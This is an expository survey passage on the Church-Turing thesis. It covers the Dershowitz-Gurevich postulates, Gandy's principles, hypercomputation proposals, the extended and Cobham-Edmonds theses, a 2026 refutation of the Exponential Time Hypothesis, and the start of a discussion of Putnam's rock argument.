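### The four postulates of Dershowitz and Gurevich

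Dershowitz and Gurevich tried to assume less about what the clerk writes down. Turing's analysis translates everything into strings of symbols, and they asked how anyone can be certain that strings can replace every elaborate arrangement of data. They proposed four postulates:

1. *Sequential time.* A calculation moves from one state to the next in separate steps, and the present state alone fixes the next. This excludes continuous processes and coin flips.
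2. *Abstract state.* A state is a collection of objects with operations and relations on them, described in a fixed, finite vocabulary. Only these operations and relations matter, so the thickness of the paper does not.
3. *Bounded exploration.* A fixed, finite list of expressions determines every step. If two states give these expressions the same values, they change in the same way.
4. *Arithmetical state.* At the start, the calculation has only its input and ordinary school arithmetic. Otherwise it could simply begin with the answers to the halting problem built in.

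Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers shows how the postulates apply. The state holds two numbers, a and b. As long as b is not 0, each step replaces a with b, and b with the remainder when a is divided by b. Starting from 48 and 18, the pairs are (48, 18), (18, 12), (12, 6) and (6, 0), so the answer is 6. However large the numbers are, each step depends only on a, b and the remainder, which school arithmetic gives as a − b × (a ÷ b), where ÷ drops any fraction. But the instruction "check whether any of the first n entries equals the last" must be split into many steps under the third postulate, because the number of entries to examine grows with n.

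The proof builds on Gurevich's earlier result that anything satisfying the first three postulates works, step for step, like a finite list of commands of the form "if this holds, change that value to this". The fourth postulate ensures that such a list starts with only arithmetic, so an ordinary computer program can carry it out. Hence every function of whole numbers that can be computed in a way that satisfies all four postulates is recursive.

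Anyone who doubts the thesis must reject at least one postulate. The mind Gödel described, which keeps acquiring new abstract terms as it works, would violate the second postulate, which fixes the vocabulary in advance. The best defence of that postulate is Kleene's reply to Gödel that an algorithm must be complete before anyone uses it.

Dershowitz and Gurevich also proved a version for calculations that use lists, graphs and other objects. It allows extra operations at the start if they are recursive once the objects are coded as numbers. Sieg objected that a proof that calculable functions are recursive should not assume that the starting operations are recursive. Boker and Dershowitz's 2005 version avoids this problem by allowing only finite data at the start, apart from the means of building the objects. They later proved that the two versions are equivalent.

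Peter Shor, who discovered the quantum algorithm for factoring numbers, objected that the postulates are "actually false in the real world" because they cover neither probabilistic nor quantum computation. In *Basic interactive algorithms*, Gurevich (2025) replied that Shor had confused two theses. The proof concerns the classical thesis of the 1930s, about deterministic calculation by rote, and he and Dershowitz had deliberately excluded probabilistic methods. Gurevich is right about the scope of the proof. Quantum computers matter to the physical thesis, but they are not a counterexample to a claim about what people can calculate with pencil and paper.

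### The doubt that remains

Jack Copeland, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the thesis, accepts Mendelson's point that vagueness alone does not make proof impossible, but denies that anyone has proved the thesis. The theorem that Dershowitz and Gurevich call "Church's Thesis" is about whatever satisfies their postulates, and does not mention effective calculability. It applies to clerks only if every effective method satisfies the postulates, which is a further thesis that the theorem does not prove. Arguments from Sieg's axioms or from Turing's list of limits on the clerk also depend on an unproved thesis that every effective method satisfies them.

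Those who think the thesis can be proved answer that every proof starts from assumptions. Results in set theory are called theorems even though the axioms of ZFC might fail to capture the idea of a set. The comparison is partly fair, but the thesis is about what people can actually do by rote, whereas most theorems of set theory are not meant to settle what people ordinarily mean by "set".

Gurevich denies that his postulates still need justifying. He calls the first almost trivial and points out that engineers have used his state machines to describe many real systems, including the internal protocols of Windows. These uses show that the postulates fit a wide range of algorithms. They are also the kind of evidence Kleene collected in 1952, a long series of successes without a counterexample.

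The axioms still improve on that evidence, because they show what would count as a counterexample. Nobody has described a method that a clerk can follow by rote but that breaks one of the axioms, for instance because a single step depends on an unlimited amount of what is on the page.

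## Whether the thesis binds every physical machine

The Church-Turing thesis of 1936 is about what a clerk can calculate by rote, so it leaves open whether some machine could do more than any clerk. The physical thesis is that no physical machine or process can do what a Turing machine cannot calculate or simulate. Whether this is true depends on the laws of physics, and Turing's analysis of the clerk does not support it. Gandy wrote in 1988 that it is "by no means obvious" that the limits Turing found apply to mechanical devices, and that Turing did not claim they do.

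People often confuse the Church-Turing thesis with the claim that no machine can compute more than a Turing machine can. In 1980 the computer scientist Allen Newell took the agreement between the definitions of Church, Turing, Post and others as a sign that no more general kind of machine exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this is arguably a fallacy, because all those definitions were attempts to capture what people can calculate by rote.

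Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018), in *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis*, distinguish three versions of the physical thesis, each stronger than the one before:

- *Modest:* every function that a physical computing system computes is computable by a Turing machine.
- *Bold:* a Turing machine can simulate every physical system, whether or not it is a computer, to any required accuracy.
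- *Super-bold:* a Turing machine can work out every aspect of how a physical system behaves, including whether it will ever do a certain thing.

### Gandy's principles for machines

Turing's clerk changes one symbol at a time, but a machine with many parts can change any number of things at once. In the Game of Life, for example, every cell on the grid is updated at the same moment, according to the state of its eight neighbours. Gandy therefore needed limits that come from physics, not from what a person can see and remember. In 1980 he assumed that a device's parts cannot be smaller than some minimum size and that no effect travels faster than light. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computation*, explain the four principles he built around these assumptions, which in plain words are:

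1. The device passes through separate states, and a fixed rule takes it from each state to the next.
2. Its parts may consist of smaller parts, and those of smaller ones still, but only down to a fixed number of levels.
3. Its basic parts come in a limited number of kinds.
4. What happens to each part depends only on a limited neighbourhood around it.

Gandy called the fourth principle, local causation, the most important. He proved that a Turing machine can calculate anything that a device satisfying all four principles can.

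*The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory* (2011) gives a simpler proof of a version of this theorem. The proof divides space into equal cubes. If a bounded region can hold only a bounded amount of information, each cube has finitely many possible states. If the laws of physics are the same everywhere, the list of states is the same for every cube. If effects travel at a limited speed, then over a short enough time a cube's next state depends only on itself and the 26 cubes that touch it. One finite table therefore covers every possible change. With two states per cube, the table has 2²⁷ lines, or about 134 million. If only a finite region is active at the start, a Turing machine can update the cubes one by one to calculate the state of the whole system at any later step.

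Physicists have long accepted the limit on speed. Arrighi and Dowek (2023) point out in *The principle of a finite density of information* that the limit on information is newer. They note that the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a related limit in 1981, though his depends on how much energy the region contains.

The theorem applies only to devices that satisfy the principles. Gandy claimed that every discrete, deterministic mechanical device satisfies them, and he argued for this without proving it. Ladha and colleagues find it difficult to imagine a buildable device that breaks the principles. Gandy excluded analogue machines, which work with continuous quantities. He also conceded that the principles fail for machines in a Newtonian world, where rigid rods can be of any length and messengers can travel at any speed.

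### Deutsch and Wolfram

In 1985 the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram independently proposed theses about physical systems in general, not only machines. Wolfram wrote that nothing physically realizable has more computing power than a universal computer, which can therefore simulate any physical system. Deutsch's version said that a universal computer of some kind can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. He pointed out that this computer cannot be a Turing machine, because classical physics allows a continuous range of states and a Turing machine works in discrete steps with discrete symbols. He proposed a universal quantum computer instead. Quantum computers appear to solve some problems much faster than Turing machines, but they compute the same functions. Later writers usually ask only for simulation to any required accuracy.

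Some very different physical systems can do everything a Turing machine can. *Universality in Computable Dynamical Systems* (González-Prieto, Miranda and Peralta-Salas, 2025) describes a steady flow of an ideal, frictionless fluid in a specially shaped three-dimensional space. Each time a fluid particle returns to a certain surface, its position represents the machine's next snapshot. This shows that physical systems can match a Turing machine's power, but not that they never exceed it. The case for the bold version rests mainly on the absence of known exceptions. Copeland and colleagues know of no empirical evidence against it, but they regard it as an open question.

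### Infinitely many steps in a finite time

An accelerating Turing machine takes one second for its first step, half a second for its second, a quarter for its third, and so on. The total after n steps is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹

which is always less than two seconds, so the machine completes infinitely many steps in two seconds. To find out whether a program halts, it writes 0 on a reserved square and starts simulating the program. If the program halts, the machine goes back and changes the 0 to a 1. If not, it never returns to that square. After two seconds the square shows the right answer in either case.

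This is a clear counterexample to the claim that no *conceivable* machine can do more than a Turing machine. It counts against the physical thesis only if someone could build it. If the machine has to move one centimetre per step, it must travel faster than light by its 36th step.

In 2001 the mathematician Brian Davies described a way around the speed limit. Each machine in his series carries out one step of the simulation and then builds a smaller, faster copy of itself to do the next. The endless series takes up little more room than the first machine and finishes in a finite time. The design works without unlimited speed, infinitely strong materials or infinite energy, but it needs matter that can be divided forever without changing its properties. Real matter consists of atoms, so the series would soon have to stop.

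General relativity offers a more serious possibility, because clocks on different paths through space and time can run at different rates. In some spacetimes that satisfy Einstein's equations, a computer could run forever while an observer waits only an hour, and any signal it sent could reach the observer within that hour. István Németi and his colleagues in Budapest proposed using a huge, slowly rotating black hole. The computer stays outside and simulates a program, with instructions to send a signal if the program halts. The observer writes "never halts", falls into the black hole, and changes the answer if a signal arrives. Németi's group says the proposal does not conflict with accepted scientific principles.

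The arrangement seems to satisfy Gandy's assumptions, since it consists of ordinary digital computers and no signal travels faster than light. But Copeland and Shagrir found that it violates his first principle, which requires each state to be fixed by the state just before it. If no signal arrives, the observer's answer follows an endless series of moments in which the computer has not yet sent one, so no state comes just before the answer. The starting conditions and the laws of physics still fix the answer, so the arrangement is deterministic in the sense physicists normally use. Gandy's theorem therefore does not rule it out, and whether it is possible depends on physics.

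### Limits from quantum physics

Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, argue that quantum effects defeat these schemes. Their simplest case uses no black hole. A traveller who accelerates away and comes back ages less than someone who stays at home, so a computer left behind has more time to work. But quantum field theory predicts that an accelerating traveller will find empty space warm, and the harder the acceleration, the hotter it gets. Let α be the computer's running time divided by the traveller's, and τ the time that passes for the traveller. If the traveller can survive temperatures up to T, then, in units that physicists choose to remove the constants,

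ln α ≤ πTτ

This allows an enormous speed-up. At room temperature, α could grow by a factor of about 2.7 every eight million-billionths of a second, though the acceleration needed would crush any traveller. But the speed-up is still finite, and no finite speed-up solves the halting problem, because there are always programs that take even more steps to halt.

In some spacetimes the speed-up looks infinite. In anti-de Sitter space, a solution of Einstein's equations with a negative cosmological constant, the computer can run forever while the observer waits a finite time. But the computer is exposed to a small constant temperature, and at any temperature above zero it will almost certainly, given infinite time, meet a particle with enough energy to destroy it.

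Black holes have the same problem and some others. They slowly evaporate, so the computer has only a finite time to run. Feeding the black hole with radiation at its own temperature could prevent this, but the radiation would eventually destroy the computer. A black hole with zero temperature would avoid that damage. For these black holes, Borsten and Kim rely on a proposed principle of quantum gravity which implies that the observer would burn up at the horizon.

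A program that never halts may also need unlimited memory, and Bekenstein's limit rules that out for a computer of fixed size and energy.

The argument against black-hole computers is strong but not conclusive, because it depends partly on unproved conjectures about quantum gravity. Borsten and Kim also assume that the observer and the computer are physical bodies, and set aside observers who travel as pure information at the speed of light.

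### Exact real numbers

Other proposals use infinitely precise quantities instead of infinitely many steps. In 1994 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag described neural networks, made of simple units joined by connections whose weights can be any real numbers. With rational weights (fractions of whole numbers), such networks can compute everything a Turing machine can and no more, since a Turing machine can do exact arithmetic with fractions. With arbitrary real weights, they can compute more than a Turing machine can.

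A single number can store an infinite list of yes-or-no answers as base-four digits, with 3 for "yes" and 1 for "no", so that 0.313… stands for yes, no, yes and so on. To read the first answer in a number x, a unit computes 4x − 2 and replaces anything below 0 by 0 and anything above 1 by 1, which gives 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". To reach the next answer, the network multiplies x by four and subtracts the digit it has just read. If the nth digit of a weight records whether the nth program halts, the network can solve the halting problem by reading that digit.

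Each of these moves also multiplies any error by four, so an error of one part in a trillion exceeds 1 after twenty moves. The network works only if its weight is exactly right to infinitely many digits, and its builder would already need the answers to set that weight. Martin Davis, who named the halting problem, made this objection to much of the work on hypercomputation, the computation, in a wide sense, of functions that no Turing machine can compute. He remarked that if non-computable inputs are permitted, non-computable outputs are attainable. The weights that a digital computer stores have finitely many digits, so they are rational.

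Davis's remark applies less neatly to a result that Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards published in 1981. They showed that the ordinary three-dimensional wave equation can turn a computable starting shape into an uncomputable result. The reason is easiest to see for a wave that starts at rest, has the same shape in every direction, and travels one metre per second. Its height at the centre after one second is the sum of the height and the slope of the starting shape one metre out.

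The starting shape is the sum of infinitely many ripples, all with height zero exactly one metre out. A Turing machine runs all programs, switching between them, and each time one halts, another ripple is added. The nth ripple is never higher than 1/2ⁿ metres, but its slope one metre out is 1/2ᵏ, where k is the number of the program that has just halted. A Turing machine can calculate the starting shape to within a millimetre from the first ten ripples, because the later ones add up to less than that. The first ten ripples don't fix the slope in the same way, because program 1 might halt only after a trillion steps, and the ripple added then would change the slope by a half. After one second, the height at the centre is the sum of 1/2ᵏ for every program k that halts, so its kth binary digit is 1 if program k halts and 0 if it does not.

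The input here is computable, but the wave must contain every ripple exactly. The fortieth ripple is already shorter than the width of an atom, so no wave in ordinary matter could carry it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether starting conditions like those of Pour-El and Richards are physically possible.

According to *Martin Davis* (2025), a survey of his work, Davis argued more generally that such devices exceed Turing machines only by violating the finiteness conditions in Turing's analysis. This applies to the ripples and the accelerating machine. The argument explains where the extra power comes from, but whether all physical systems meet those conditions is a question for physics. Davis did not rule out that a new development might lead to a physical realisation of an uncomputable quantity.

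Gandy based a challenge on a similar idea in a 1993 manuscript that Copeland and Shagrir quote. He claimed that nobody could design an analogue machine to determine correctly every time which of the first J programs halt without knowing a limit on how long the halting ones take. With that limit, an ordinary computer could do the job by running each program for that long. The physicist Tien Kieu replied that his proposed quantum device would produce the limit as an output and make errors as unlikely as one wished. Other researchers have disputed whether his device would work.

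Randomness also gives uncomputable output, since no Turing machine can print an endless random sequence of coin flips. But coin flips don't let a machine answer definite questions that a Turing machine can't. If a machine that uses them gives the right answer more than half the time, a Turing machine can find that answer by following every possible series of flips until more than half give the same one.

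### The spectral gap

In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that it is undecidable whether a material has a spectral gap, which is a jump between its lowest possible energy and the next lowest. In a gapless material the possible energies run on continuously from the lowest, and the material behaves very differently. Cubitt and his colleagues showed how to translate any program into a description of the forces between neighbouring atoms on a flat grid, so that whether the material has a gap depends on whether the program halts. A general method for working out from the forces whether there is a gap would therefore solve the halting problem.

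The proof concerns grids of unlimited size. For any finite sample, a Turing machine can calculate the energies as accurately as required, so the result counts only against the super-bold version of the physical thesis, not the bold version. Similarly, each step of a universal Turing machine is computable, even though no general method can determine whether the machine will ever halt. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) makes the same distinction, arguing that undecidable statements in physics show that our knowledge is limited, not that nature carries out uncomputable processes.

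The result also doesn't give experimenters a way to solve the halting problem. A sample may seem gapless until it reaches a certain size and then show a gap, and no Turing machine can calculate that size in every case. Cubitt and his colleagues acknowledged that their model materials are artificial, and did not know whether the result extends to more natural ones.

### What would count as evidence

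Suppose someone offers a sealed box that takes any program and prints "halts" or "never halts". One wrong answer would refute the claim that it solves the halting problem, but no finite number of right answers could prove it, because a Turing machine could have the same answers built into its rule table.

Checking the answers is another difficulty. Running a program can confirm that it halts, but confirming that it never halts takes a proof, and a Turing machine could find any proof from a fixed set of axioms by searching. A Turing machine could therefore also have reached every answer we confirm in these ways. It would be remarkable if the box correctly settled Antihydra and the other undecided six-state machines before mathematicians did, but a very good theorem-proving program might do the same.

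Better evidence would come from how the box works. Physicists would need a well-tested theory implying that it completes infinitely many steps or uses an exact uncomputable quantity, and experiments confirming that part of the theory. Even with such evidence, the conclusion would rest on trusting the theory beyond what anyone had measured. Signals with no speed limit or matter that can be divided forever would count against Gandy's assumptions, but neither would be enough to build a hypercomputer. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) suggests that the real question may be whether we could ever confirm such a power.

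Finite observations cannot prove the physical thesis either. In *Remarks on the Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, Aaronson regards it as an empirical claim that has held up remarkably well since the 1930s. He gives the accelerating machine and the relativistic computer as examples of what would refute it. Physicists accept other general laws on the same kind of evidence, and nobody has observed a process that a Turing machine provably cannot simulate.

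## Speed, interaction and parallel work

Two programs can compute the same function in very different ways. One version of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor takes remainders, and another repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. For 1,000,000 and 3, the first version reaches the remainder 1 with one division, but the second needs 333,333 subtractions. The Church-Turing thesis concerns only which functions an effective method can compute, so it does not distinguish between them.

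Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, studies programs and computations instead of functions. He counts every program that implements the subtraction version of Euclid's algorithm as an implementation of the remainder version, because repeated subtraction is one way of finding a remainder. But not every implementation of the remainder version implements the subtraction version, since a program can also find remainders by long division. In his view, the recursive functions are not a model of computation, because their definition specifies what to compute but not how.

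The thesis also does not cover how many steps a calculation takes, how many parts of a machine work at once, or how a program handles inputs that arrive while it is running. Some computer scientists therefore think that Turing machines leave out much of what computing is.

### Palindromes and the extended thesis

A palindrome is a word that reads the same backwards, such as "level". To test a word of n letters, a Turing machine with one tape can remember the first letter in its state, erase it, go to the far end, compare, erase the last letter, and come back for the next pair. The trips get shorter, but they add up to about n²/2 moves, which is half a million for 1,000 letters. A machine with two tapes can copy the word onto the second tape, go back to the start of one copy, and then compare the copies letter by letter, reading them in opposite directions. That takes about 3n moves, or 3,000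 for the same word. Ladha and colleagues note that one tape always requires a number of steps proportional to at least n², so a cleverer program cannot close this gap.

A machine with one tape can simulate T steps of a machine with several tapes in about T² steps. An ordinary computer can fetch items from memory by address, which a Turing machine cannot, but a machine with several tapes can still simulate T of its steps in about T³. These slowdowns are polynomial, meaning bounded by a fixed power of T. An exponential slowdown, such as 2ᵀ, is far worse. When T is 100, T³ is a million, while 2ᵀ has 31 digits.

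According to the extended thesis, a Turing machine can imitate any reasonable computing device with at most a polynomial slowdown. In a 2003 version quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrew Yao concluded that engineers who want more efficient computers need only improve the technology behind existing designs, because no new design would bring more than a polynomial gain. Dorit Aharonov and Umesh Vazirani state a more cautious version, in which the Turing machine may flip coins.

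A polynomial slowdown can still be enormous. If a computer does a billion steps in one second, a machine that needs the cube of that many steps would take about 30 billion years at the same speed. The extended thesis is about how running time grows with the size of a problem, so it does not imply that Turing machines are a practical way to run software.

The word "reasonable" excludes devices that can do too much work in one step. A machine that could multiply numbers of any length in one step could start from 2 and, by squaring its result 50 times, reach a number with more than a quadrillion binary digits. A Turing machine would need over a quadrillion steps just to write that number down. An analogue machine's running time can also understate its work if the machine relies on very high precision. In 1986 Anastasios Vergis, Kenneth Steiglitz and Bradley Dickinson counted precision as a resource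 alongside time and energy. They showed that if a certain hard problem takes exponential time on digital machines, as most researchers believed, an analogue machine that solves it must use an exponential amount of some resource.

### Many parts at once

Parallel machines save time by dividing up the work. To add 1,024 numbers, 512 processors can each add a pair, 256 can then add the results in pairs, and so on until one total is left after ten rounds. A single processor needs 1,023 additions. A Turing machine has to do the processors' work one step at a time, so it is slower by a factor of roughly the number of processors, not counting the time it spends moving along its tape.

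This slowdown would be exponential only if the number of processors grew exponentially with the size of the problem. Gandy's physical assumptions about parallel machines rule that out. The 2011 proof of his theorem divides space into cubes, and no effect travels further than one cube per step. After t steps, the state of a given cube therefore depends on at most (2t + 1)³ cubes. A single machine can update all of them t times, in about 8t⁴ updates for large t, so any parallel machine of this kind obeys the extended thesis.

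The calculation assumes that listing the state of every cube describes the whole machine. That assumption fails in quantum physics.

### Quantum computers

A quantum computer works on qubits, units of memory whose joint state cannot generally be described by listing the state of each qubit separately. The usual description of n qubits uses 2ⁿ numbers, one for each possible row of n binary digits. A Turing machine can keep these numbers on its tape, to any accuracy required, and update them after every operation. For 50 qubits the list has about a quadrillion numbers, and each further qubit doubles its length. But the list is always finite, so a Turing machine can eventually calculate how likely each result is. Quantum computers therefore compute no new functions and do not contradict the original thesis.

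Quantum computers threaten the extended thesis because nobody knows how to simulate them in general on ordinary computers without an exponential slowdown. Shor's quantum algorithm factors a number in a time that grows polynomially with its length, and no known algorithm for ordinary computers does so. To refute the extended thesis this way, someone would have to build large quantum computers and also prove that no ordinary algorithm can match them. Ladha and colleagues point out that such a proof would show that some problems solvable with a polynomial amount of tape are not solvable in polynomial time, which theorists have long failed to prove.

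Leonid Levin, a founder of the theory of computational complexity, takes the extended thesis as a reason to think that nobody can build a quantum computer with this advantage. The mathematician Gil Kalai starts from his view that such machines are impossible and concludes that the thesis is true. Levin's argument is weaker because the extended thesis is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it comes from machines that do not use quantum effects to compute, so we can infer little from it about machines that do. Kalai's argument depends on physics, and experiments could prove him wrong.

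### Polynomial time and feasibility

In 1965 Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds separately suggested polynomial time as the test of whether a calculation is feasible, not just possible in principle. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input. The idea that the feasible problems are those in P is now called the Cobham-Edmonds thesis, although both men proposed it only as a useful idea.

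Edmonds's problem was to form as many pairs as possible from a group of people, given a list of the pairs willing to work together. With 100 people and 1,000 willing pairs, trying every selection of pairs would mean checking 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Edmonds's algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to the number of willing pairs times the square of the number of people, or about ten million steps in this case.

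Cobham noticed that P stays the same when one changes the type of Turing machine. Recognizing palindromes takes about n steps on one type and n² on another, but both are polynomial. With a stricter limit, such as n² steps, the set of solvable problems would depend on the machine. An algorithm could also exceed the limit by calling another that meets it. If an algorithm takes n² steps and each of them calls a second algorithm that takes n² steps, the total is n⁴.

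One objection is that P allows algorithms that take n¹⁰⁰ steps, which nobody could use. Ladha and colleagues reply that such algorithms rarely turn up for problems people care about, and that once someone finds a polynomial algorithm, the exponent tends to fall. The time for factoring polynomials, for example, fell from about n⁸ in 1982 to about n³. No theorem guarantees that this historical pattern will continue.

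Some methods are also practical even though they do not run in polynomial time. Each Fibonacci number (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on) after the first two is the sum of the previous two, so computing them seems as feasible as any calculation. But the millionth has about 690,000 binary digits, while the input, one million, has only 20. The output's length grows exponentially with the input's, so no algorithm can write it in polynomial time. The simplex method for planning problems takes exponential time on specially constructed cases but is fast on those that arise in practice.

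In their 2026 paper, Ladha and colleagues ask whether the Cobham-Edmonds thesis can have a justification as good as Turing's. They repeat his argument with a clerk who has only a feasible amount of paper and time. This gives a Turing machine with a feasible limit on its steps, but the argument does not show that this limit is polynomial. Gandy's argument and Kripke's argument from deduction have the same gap. In Gandy's case, a Turing machine needs about f² steps to imitate a machine that takes f steps, so one has to assume that f² steps are feasible whenever f steps are.

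They then argue that philosophical analysis alone cannot fill the gap. Their example is a clerk who may also flip coins and make occasional mistakes. They think an argument that tied ordinary feasible calculation to P would also tie this clerk's work to BPP, the class of problems that a coin-flipping machine can solve in polynomial time with a bounded chance of error. The argument would then have to settle whether P and BPP are the same, which was an open problem when they wrote in July 2026.

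This claim goes too far, because someone could correctly match each informal idea with its class without knowing whether the two classes coincide, just as one can precisely define two sets of numbers without knowing whether they are equal. The rest of the criticism is sound. Turing's analysis shows why a clerk's method must be finite, but "feasible" has no comparably definite limit, and computer scientists chose polynomials largely because they are convenient and stable.

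### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the letters makes a formula such as "(p or q or not r) and (not p or r or s)" true. Each bracket joins three letters or their negations with "or". A truth table settles the question in 2ⁿ rows for n letters. By 2026 researchers had found algorithms that take about 1.307ⁿ steps, which is still exponential. In a 1999 paper, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which exponential growth is unavoidable because, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps.

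OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its AI had refuted the hypothesis, and released a computer-checked proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the details in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch. Apart from a polynomial factor, the new algorithm takes at most

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

steps, where C is a constant. The n in the exponent is in effect divided by √(log n) / log log n, which grows without limit, so for large enough n the exponent falls below cn for any c. But the divisor grows extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is only about 1.5 when n is 2¹⁰⁰, and about 7.5 when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Anthropic released its own proof, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler ones.

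The algorithm has no practical use as it stands. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with this running time tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Fortnow predicted in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version would ever beat the programs people already use to solve such formulas.

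Neither the original thesis nor the extended one depended on the hypothesis. The truth table already computed the same function as the new algorithm, and a Turing machine can carry out both. The extended thesis compares devices, and a faster algorithm on one reasonable device is also faster on the others, up to a polynomial factor. The refutation weakens many results that assumed the hypothesis. For example, the obvious way to find k people who all know each other in a group of n is to try every set of k, which takes about nᵏ steps. The hypothesis implied that no method could do much better as k grows. That may still be true, but the hypothesis can no longer be used to support it.

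P versus NP also remains open. NP contains the problems whose solutions a Turing machine can check in polynomial time, and the question is whether all of them are in P. Every NP problem can be translated into 3-SAT, so a polynomial algorithm for 3-SAT would put them all in P, but the new algorithm is far from polynomial. Its small gain also does not carry over to every NP problem. For instance, translating the problem of finding the shortest tour through a list of cities into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears.

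Fortnow points out in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that whether P equals NP might matter less in practice than people expect. P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, or the two could differ while existing programs handle the cases people care about. Both possibilities are reasons not to equate "polynomial" with "feasible".

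### Interaction

In 1997 the computer scientist Peter Wegner argued that interaction is more powerful than algorithms, and he and Dina Goldin developed the claim over the following decade. A standard Turing machine receives its whole input at the start, works alone and gives one answer. An airline ticketing system is meant to run indefinitely, and what customers ask for next depends on what it has just offered them, so nobody could write its complete input on a tape beforehand. Wegner and Goldin accepted the 1936 thesis about functions but rejected the stronger claim that a Turing machine can do everything a computer does. Goldin's alternative, the persistent Turing machine, receives its inputs one at a time and keeps the contents of a working tape between inputs.

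The standard reply is that a Turing machine can still simulate the inputs and outputs. A chess program's opponent chooses moves in response to the program's, so nobody can list them in advance. But if the program is ordinary deterministic software, its tenth move is a computable function of the opponent's moves up to that point. A Turing machine with those moves on its tape can compute the program's next move, and repeat this when the opponent moves again. If the opponent is also a program, one Turing machine can simulate the whole game.

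The opponent might instead supply answers that no Turing machine can compute, such as which programs halt. Davis's remark about non-computable inputs then applies, since the extra power comes from the opponent. In 1939 Turing described machines that consult such a source, which he called an oracle.

The reply succeeds as a defence of the thesis, but Wegner and Goldin are still right that a function from one input to one output is a poor description of much software. A ticket system may answer the same request differently an hour later because the seats have gone, so a description of the system has to cover its replies to whole histories of requests. Timing matters too, since a car's brake controller has failed if it computes the right response a minute late.

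### Algorithms of every kind

Gurevich, in his 2025 paper, treats interaction as a normal part of algorithms. One of his examples is an old ruler-and-compass construction for drawing a line from a point q that just touches a circle:

1. Find the midpoint between q and the circle's centre.
2. Draw a second circle around that midpoint, passing through q.
3. Choose a point where the two circles meet.
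4. Draw the line through q and that point.

The circles meet at two points, and the third instruction does not specify which to use. Gurevich holds that an algorithm is deterministic, so he assigns the choice to the environment, which supplies it as an oracle's answer to the algorithm's query.

Gurevich treats random methods the same way. A simple test of whether n is prime picks a random number a between 2 and n − 2 and divides aⁿ⁻¹ by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always 1. For n = 15 and a = 2, the remainder is 4, so 15 is not prime. The algorithm does the arithmetic, and an oracle supplies a. He says the same approach covers quantum algorithms, with nature supplying the measurement results. Even Euclid's method relies on something outside itself if its instructions include "take the remainder" without explaining how.

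Apart from the oracle's answers, such an algorithm satisfies the first three postulates that he and Dershowitz used in their proof of the thesis, but the proof does not cover what the oracle does. A fair coin is harmless as an oracle, but a source of answers to the halting problem would also count as one.

Textbooks often state the thesis for algorithms in general, without mentioning human calculation. The computer scientist David Harel, for example, wrote in 1992 that a Turing machine can solve any problem for which we can find an algorithm in some programming language. In a 2019 paper, Gurevich argued that a thesis covering every kind of algorithm cannot possibly be true, because the notion of an algorithm keeps expanding. Logicians of the 1930s had a settled idea of a step-by-step method. Since then, computer scientists have added probabilistic, quantum and distributed algorithms, as well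 as some based on slime mould. Gurevich compares this to how mathematicians extended "number" from the positive integers to fractions, real numbers and complex numbers.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the computer scientist Jon Doyle suggested in 2002 that a molecule's settling into equilibrium could count as a basic step in an algorithm, since it happens reliably and without thought. If the result of some such process were uncomputable, a method that used it would be an algorithm in this wider sense and would refute the general thesis.

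The growth of the concept of an algorithm shows that the general thesis could fail, but only a counterexample would show that it does. A Turing machine can calculate the results of the parallel and quantum algorithms known so far, and Doyle's suggestion would refute the thesis only if nature contains a suitable process. Gurevich's argument is stronger against the idea that anyone could prove the general thesis once and for all, since a proof would have to cover kinds of algorithm that nobody has thought of yet.

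## Which physical systems compute, and whether minds do

The Church-Turing thesis concerns which functions an effective method can compute, and it provides no test for whether a particular object is computing one. A laptop computes and a rock apparently doesn't, but philosophers have found the difference hard to state, because a Turing machine is a mathematical object and a laptop is a physical one. The question matters most for brains. According to the computational theory of mind, thinking is a kind of computation, and that theory has little content if everything computes.

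### Putnam's rock

In the 1960s, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an early, simple account of which physical systems compute. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains it, an object performs a computation if we can match its physical states to those of the computation, so that the object's states change in step with the computation's. In a laptop, a high voltage might stand for 1 and a low voltage for 0.

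In 1988 Putnam argued that matching of this sort is far too easy. He considered finite-state machines that take no input and simply pass from state to state. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the argument for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Putnam assumed that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it. Its condition in each of the seven minutes therefore differs from its condition in the others, and we can label the seven conditions as we like:

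| Minute starting | Rock's condition | Labels for a two-state machine | Labels for a three-state machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s₁ | A | A |
| 12:01 | s₂ | B | B |
| 12:02 | s₃ | A | C |
| 12:03 | s₄ | B | A |
| 12:04 | s₅ | A | B |
| 12:05 | s₆ | B | C |
| 12:06 | s₇ | A | A |

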